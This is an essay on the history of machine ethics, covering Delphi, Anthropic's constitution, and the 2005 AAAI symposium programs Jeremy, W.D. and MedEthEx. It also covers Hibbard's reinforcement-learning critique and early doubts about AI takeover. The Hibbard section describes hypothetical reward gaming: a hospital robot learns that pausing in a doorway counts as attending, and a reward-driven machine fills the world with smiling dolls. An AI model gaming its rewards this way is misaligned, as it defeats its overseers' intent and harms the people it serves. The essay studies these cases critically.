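In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, named after the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and not Colin Allen, released a model called Delphi and a public website for it. Visitors could type in a situation and get back a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), describes training a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of data combined from several sources. Delphi is a fairly pure example of the bottom-up approach, because it learned from people's judgements and had no stated theory to apply.

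Colin Allen sharply criticised Delphi in the Carnegie Council podcast. The system classed mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, apparently because of the word "violently", but classed committing genocide to save a certain number of people as acceptable. Users quickly got it to produce racist and sexist answers, and Delphi's team added warnings that it was only a research experiment. Allen himself got the answer that it was unacceptable to put a system on the internet that gives moral judgements to ordinary users. He thought the team should have foreseen all this from earlier chatbots. On theory, he objected that the team had dismissed the top-down approach because philosophers had got nowhere with it, and had never considered a hybrid.

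Of the two famous mistakes, the genocide verdict better supports a hybrid. The potato verdict looks like a failure to understand an English sentence, and a better language model would probably avoid it without any stated principles. A firm principle could have overruled the genocide verdict, but the principle would have to apply to what a sentence means, because a filter that condemned every sentence containing the word "genocide" would also condemn preventing one.

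Just over three years later, the Delphi team published a longer account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They point out that millions of people already use chatbots and similar systems to help them make decisions, which is a reason to study machine morality even if the first attempts are poor. They describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledge its biases and its limited awareness of other cultures. They base their method on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to look for moral principles by starting from competent people's judgements of particular cases. They also test a hybrid in which stated principles constrain the learned judgements. This brought them close to Allen's position, though their approach is still built on the learned judgements.

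### Training on a written constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has a constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. A developer can use a text like this by training a model on documents that explain and discuss it.

Anthropic's use of a constitution to train Claude resembles the hybrid approach of 2005, because people write down principles and the machine learns its behaviour. The constitution also gives reasons for its instructions, and Anthropic hopes to shape Claude's character, which is close to the role that Allen and Wallach gave to virtue. These similarities do not show that Anthropic took the idea from them.

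The comparison fails at the step Allen considered hardest. In his hybrid, the machine reviews its own conduct against its principles and may revise either. Training on documents changes the network that produces all of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't create a separate part that holds the principles and checks each act against them. Anyone can read the constitution, but reading it won't show whether a particular sentence affected a particular decision. If the text is mistaken, people have to notice and rewrite it.

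Such training also might not carry over to unfamiliar situations. When the robot learned from nurses' verdicts, the guarantee held only for new cases from the same source as the old ones, and learning from documents doesn't remove that limit. A hospital robot trained on documents might explain well why it should keep a promise to a patient, but still break one on a ward unlike any in its training.

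## What did the 2005 symposium produce, and what did its critics find missing?

By the time Allen, Smit and Wallach published their three approaches, other researchers had programs to present. In early November 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its Fall Symposium series in Arlington, Virginia, which included a meeting on machine ethics. The meeting's organisers were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, and the computer scientist Chris Armen. They wanted people from both disciplines to agree on goals and the research needed to reach them. Computer ethics had left ethical reasoning to people, but the organisers wanted some machines to do it too, and hoped that programming a moral theory would expose its faults.

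The AAAI (2005) report contains 19 papers, on subjects ranging from Kant's ethics to the legal status of a nonbiological machine. One is Allen, Wallach and Smit's companion paper on top-down and bottom-up methods. The Andersons and Armen described two prototypes, Jeremy and W.D.

### Jeremy

Jeremy takes its name from Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as a kind of arithmetic. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it works. The user describes an action, names a person it affects, and chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods. The user then does the same for every other person and every other action. Jeremy turns "very pleasurable" into 2 and "very displeasurable" into −2, with 1, 0 and −1 in between. "Very likely" becomes 0.8, "somewhat likely" 0.5 and "not very likely" 0.2. For each action it computes

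net pleasure = Σ (pleasureᵢ × likelihoodᵢ)

over everyone affected, and presents the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

A user might enter the case of the last dose like this:

| | Dose to the first patient | Dose to the second patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First patient | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Second patient | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Nurse who promised | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
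| Net pleasure | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Jeremy would choose the first patient. But if the user thinks the second patient is "very likely" to suffer without the drug, instead of "somewhat likely", the −1.0 becomes −1.6, the first total drops to zero, and the second patient gets the dose. The scales are also too coarse to separate a nurse's brief embarrassment from a week of mild pain. A fuller version of the sum, which multiplies each term by how long the feeling lasts, would help.

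Anderson and colleagues concluded that, given the same data, a machine could follow this theory at least as well as people can, because it does the arithmetic strictly, has no favourites and can consider every possible action. They were describing an ideal version, whereas Jeremy compares only the actions its user thinks of, and the user can favour some people by entering generous estimates for them.

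Their more basic objection was that the theory itself can allow one unimportant person to be killed to save five important ones. On Jeremy's scales, five people who are very likely to benefit greatly add 8 to the total, and the victim subtracts only 1.6.

### W.D. and the problem of weights

For their second prototype, the Andersons and Armen turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no single principle could capture morality. Ross listed seven prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. In his account, avoiding harm is a separate duty from doing good and a stronger one, which is why killing one person to save five is wrong. Ross advised people to use intuition when duties conflict, but Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like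 doing.

W.D. replaces the intuition with a calculation. According to *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), the user enters a value for how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the program picks the action with the highest weighted sum. The weights come from cases in which a person has specified the right answer.

Suppose only two duties matter in the hospital. Giving the dose to the first patient scores 1 for keeping promises and 1 for doing good, and giving it to the second scores −1 and 2. If both weights start at 1, the totals are 2 and 1, so the first patient gets the dose. An ethicist then says this was a mistake. In one standard method of learning weights, the program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's and adds a fraction of each difference to the matching weight. The differences here are −2 for promises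 and 1 for doing good. If the fraction is a quarter, the weight on promises falls to 0.5 and the weight on doing good rises to 1.25. The totals are now 1.75 and 2, so the second patient gets the dose.

This correction also changes how the program treats every other promise. Adding more cases may repair any damage, but for some sets of cases no weights will work. The Andersons and Armen encountered this problem with MedEthEx, a program they presented at a sister symposium on care for the elderly. It advises on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties involved are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy.

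In one of the four training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists would accept his refusal. Accepting scores 3 points better than trying again on autonomy, but 4 points worse on each of the other duties. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Here the ethicists would try again, which scores 2 points better on avoiding harm and on doing good but 2 points worse on autonomy.

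Call the weights h for avoiding harm, g for doing good and a for autonomy. A weighted sum gets the first case right only if

3a > 4(h + g)

and the second only if

h + g > a.

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 4(h + g) > 4a, and combining this with the first line gives 3a > 4a. That is possible only if a is negative, which the other two training cases rule out. No fixed weight for autonomy fits all the cases, because a fully autonomous refusal outweighs even the patient's death, while a less than fully autonomous refusal can be outweighed by a fairly small harm.

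Anderson and colleagues therefore replaced linear weights with inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for rules that cover all the right answers in its training cases and none of the wrong ones. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes W.D. as already working this way, but W.D. seems more likely to have used a weighted sum, since the Andersons and Armen gave the weakness of linear weights as a reason for the change.

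From four training cases, MedEthEx learned that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. This principle settles all 18 possible cases of the dilemma, since a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and there are three levels each of harm and lost benefit. The worker should accept the refusal in 11 cases and challenge it in 7.

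Anderson and colleagues called the result philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. The demonstration is elegant, but an ethicist could have filled in a table of 18 answers in an afternoon. Somebody also has to make the hardest judgement before the program starts. By the team's own criteria, a refusal based on irrational fear is not fully autonomous, so that person has to decide that a religious objection to medicine is different and enter the decision into MedEthEx as a number.

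The Andersons and Armen had practical reasons for building an adviser first. People can supply information that a machine can't gather, the public will accept advice more readily than autonomous action, and the adviser can pass a case to its user when ethicists disagree. An autonomous machine may not have that last option, for example when two patients need the same dose and can't wait for ethicists to agree. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that deciding not to act also has moral consequences.

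### Other ways to program ethics

Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die, each with a motive, a consequence and a verdict. Without any stated principle, the network then gave plausible verdicts on cases it had not seen. But it couldn't give reasons for them, and Guarini doubted that learning from cases was enough on its own. People who find that two of their verdicts conflict usually look for a relevant difference between the cases, and Guarini thought that revising verdicts in this way required principles.

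Bruce McLaren's two programs leave the verdict to a person because he thought ethical problems were too ill-defined to be decided automatically. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, to only one, or more strongly to one. SIROCCO takes a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier cases and principles that may be relevant. SIROCCO retrieved useful material but did worse than an ethics review board given the same task.

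Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello wanted to use deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, to prove that a robot would follow a code of conduct. In its standard form, O(p) means that p is obligatory, and ¬O(¬p) means that p is permissible because its opposite is not obligatory. Once somebody has written the code in this language, software can try to prove that the robot will do everything the code requires and nothing it forbids. If one rule obliges a hospital robot to give a patient a dose and another obliges it not to, the software can expose the contradiction. It can't determine which rule to change, because Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello deliberately took no position on what the code should contain. Their proofs could make a robot more trustworthy to people who already accept its code, provided the robot's information about the ward is accurate.

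The philosopher James Moor, who contributed to the symposium, distinguished several levels of ethical agent. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent because its designers built safety into it, while an explicit one uses ethical knowledge in its own decisions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and people are the only known examples. Steve Torrance's paper, *A Robust View of Machine Ethics*, argued that no machine of metal and silicon could ever be a full agent, because only organic beings are genuinely sentient and only sentient beings are proper subjects of moral concern or appraisal.

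The first premise is the doubtful one. Every being that people confidently regard as sentient is organic, but that could be because nobody has built the right sort of machine. Better behaviour wouldn't refute Torrance, because his claim is about what a machine is made of. The claim also doesn't count against MedEthEx or a robot with a proved code, since the Andersons were aiming only for explicit agents.

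### The paper the organisers turned down

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted a paper about machines far more intelligent than people. The organisers rejected it but invited him to present a poster. In his reply, *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic. This was an exaggeration, since Jeremy uses arithmetic and McLaren's programs compare cases. His objection that the symposium had neglected reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that increase them, was better founded.

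Hibbard thought that reinforcement learning was "the essence of intelligence". In his view, an intelligent machine learns a model of the world so that it can work out which actions led to which rewards. If designers add ethical rules in logic but don't change the rewards, the machine is liable to learn behavior that overrides the rules. For example, a hospital robot might have a rule against leaving a patient unattended while its designers reward it for fast deliveries. It could learn that pausing in the doorway counts as attending. Hibbard therefore wanted designers to build the ethics into the rewards.

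This criticism still holds, because developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, and none of the symposium's prototypes offers much help in choosing the rewards. Hibbard also expected machines to model the world by learning to predict what they would sense, which resembles how language models learn by predicting text.

His own proposal was less convincing. In the rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) suggested rewarding machines for people's happiness, specifically their long-term satisfaction with life. How much the long term counts depends on a discount rate. Suppose an action gives someone 10 units of pleasure now but takes away 2 units a year for the next ten years. If the machine counts each year half as much as the one before, the action's value is about 8. If it counts each year 95% as much as the one before,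 the value is about −5, so the machine would not take the action.

Critics had objected in online discussions that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard replied that this was absurd because a superintelligent machine would recognise people and their happiness better than we do. But a machine could distinguish dolls from people and still make dolls if its reward went up whenever a smile appeared. His reply works only if the reward depends on the machine's best understanding of who is happy, and he didn't explain how to arrange that.

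Two of Hibbard's other suggestions conflict. He wanted machines to give priority to the least happy people. To stop them from killing anyone who was inconsolably miserable, he also wanted them to keep counting people after death, at the lowest possible level of happiness. Taken literally, the two suggestions mean that once anyone has died, the least happy person is dead and the machine can do nothing to raise the minimum. Hibbard noticed a similar problem with inconsolable people who are still alive, but said only that machines should avoid it.

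Hibbard also complained that the symposium had barely discussed what intelligent machines would do to society. He expected them eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and to give great power to whoever controlled them. He called for a broad public movement in favour of regulating their design, with international treaties. He said the organisers had also rejected a paper on these issues by a well-known writer on AI ethics.

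### Is any moral theory precise enough?

Hibbard thought the symposium had put ethics in the wrong part of the machine. Four years later, *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) described a difficulty that arises wherever the designer puts ethics. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their results, and utilitarianism is the best known of them. Some machine ethics researchers had proposed such theories for AMAs, while acknowledging that there were many versions. Shulman and colleagues argued that consequentialism contains numerous "free variables" whose values a designer has to choose, though people's intuitions conflict about which values are best.

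For example, suppose one policy leads to 10 million people with a well-being of 8 each, and another to 20 million with 5 each. The second has the higher total, 100 million against 80 million, but the first has the higher average. Someone who programs "the best consequences for everyone" has to choose between total and average. Several choices like this are built into Jeremy without being highlighted. It counts pleasure rather than, say, whether people get what they want, and it treats a small certain benefit as equal to a larger uncertain one if size times probability is the same for both.

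In a hospital the differences may rarely matter, and a person can overrule the program. They matter more for the human-level AMAs that Shulman and colleagues considered next. They compared these machines with humans who believe in the same principles. A human utilitarian who calculates that it would be best to kill an innocent person usually has sympathies and habits that hold them back, but a machine with only the theory would have nothing to stop it. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would need to draw on moral psychology to succeed fully.

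Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took up the subject in "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" (2012). *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* cites them in connection with the worry that ethics is too complex for simple formalizations, but argues that having to be formal is useful because it forces people to give up intuitions that prevent a coherent theory. That approach is reasonable in moral philosophy, where a mistaken theory can be withdrawn, but riskier for instructing a powerful machine, since one of the discarded intuitions might have been right.

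### Why the early authors looked to the near term

In 2006, Allen, Wallach and Smit gave these fears little weight. They wrote that advanced robots would not "enslave or exterminate us", and called it a safe bet that the disasters in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not happen by 2029 and 2199, the dates they took from the films. They focused instead on small steps from existing technology, such as driverless trains, which might one day have to choose between hitting five workers and hitting a child. Engineers could start on such problems without first resolving questions about superintelligence.

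That is a good reason to work on trains, but it doesn't make a takeover unlikely. In the same article, Allen and colleagues said they were not futurists and didn't know whether the apparent barriers to AI were "real or illusory". So they had little basis for ruling out what machines might do once the barriers were gone.

In a 2021 interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues), Michael Anderson recalled that most people had regarded machine ethics as science fiction, and that the Andersons had purposely kept to immediate, practical problems, partly to persuade them otherwise. He still thought it uncertain whether superintelligence would become real, but he added that if people gave little thought to how such machines should treat them, they would probably have little say in how they were treated.

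Allen gave more theoretical grounds for doubt in his 2011 essay *The Future of Moral Machines*. He was sceptical of the "singularity", a predicted point at which machines suddenly surpass human intelligence, and thought that "friendly A.I." would need considerable scientific progress in several areas. Its advocates assumed that intelligence is fundamentally computation, but newer work on brains and learning suggested that abstract algorithms working on symbols with fixed meanings could not produce flexible behaviour. He still expected the newer approaches to yield better simulations of intelligent agents, which would control more and more machines.

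The philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied to Allen online that following moral principles was the wrong goal. Dancy argued that small differences between situations can change what is right, and that no set of rules determines how. He thought a machine should instead be able to pick the appropriate response, and might learn to do so from cases, as children do. Allen agreed with much of this. He saw the main moral theories as sources of considerations that might matter in a case, and thought they were most useful for judging an action afterwards.

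Later events support Allen and Dancy on method, since the most capable systems learned from examples. Allen's view of the timing has held up less well. In 2011 he wrote that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, seemed very remote, but about twelve years later GPT-4 passed the comparative moral Turing test, at least on written judgements.

The near-term strategy also assumed that designers could treat everyday machines separately from very general ones. Chatbots are both, so a method that works only for a known list of duties in one kind of dilemma covers little of what they do. There is still little evidence about takeover itself. The first of the film dates is more than two years away, and we can infer little about machines more capable than today's from the fact that no takeover has happened so far.

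Susan and Michael Anderson had a different worry about systems that learn from unvetted data. In the 2021 interview they said that nobody could see how to guarantee that such systems would behave ethically, and that people would probably not accept them without a guarantee. The spread of chatbots shows that they were wrong about acceptance, though there is still no such guarantee.
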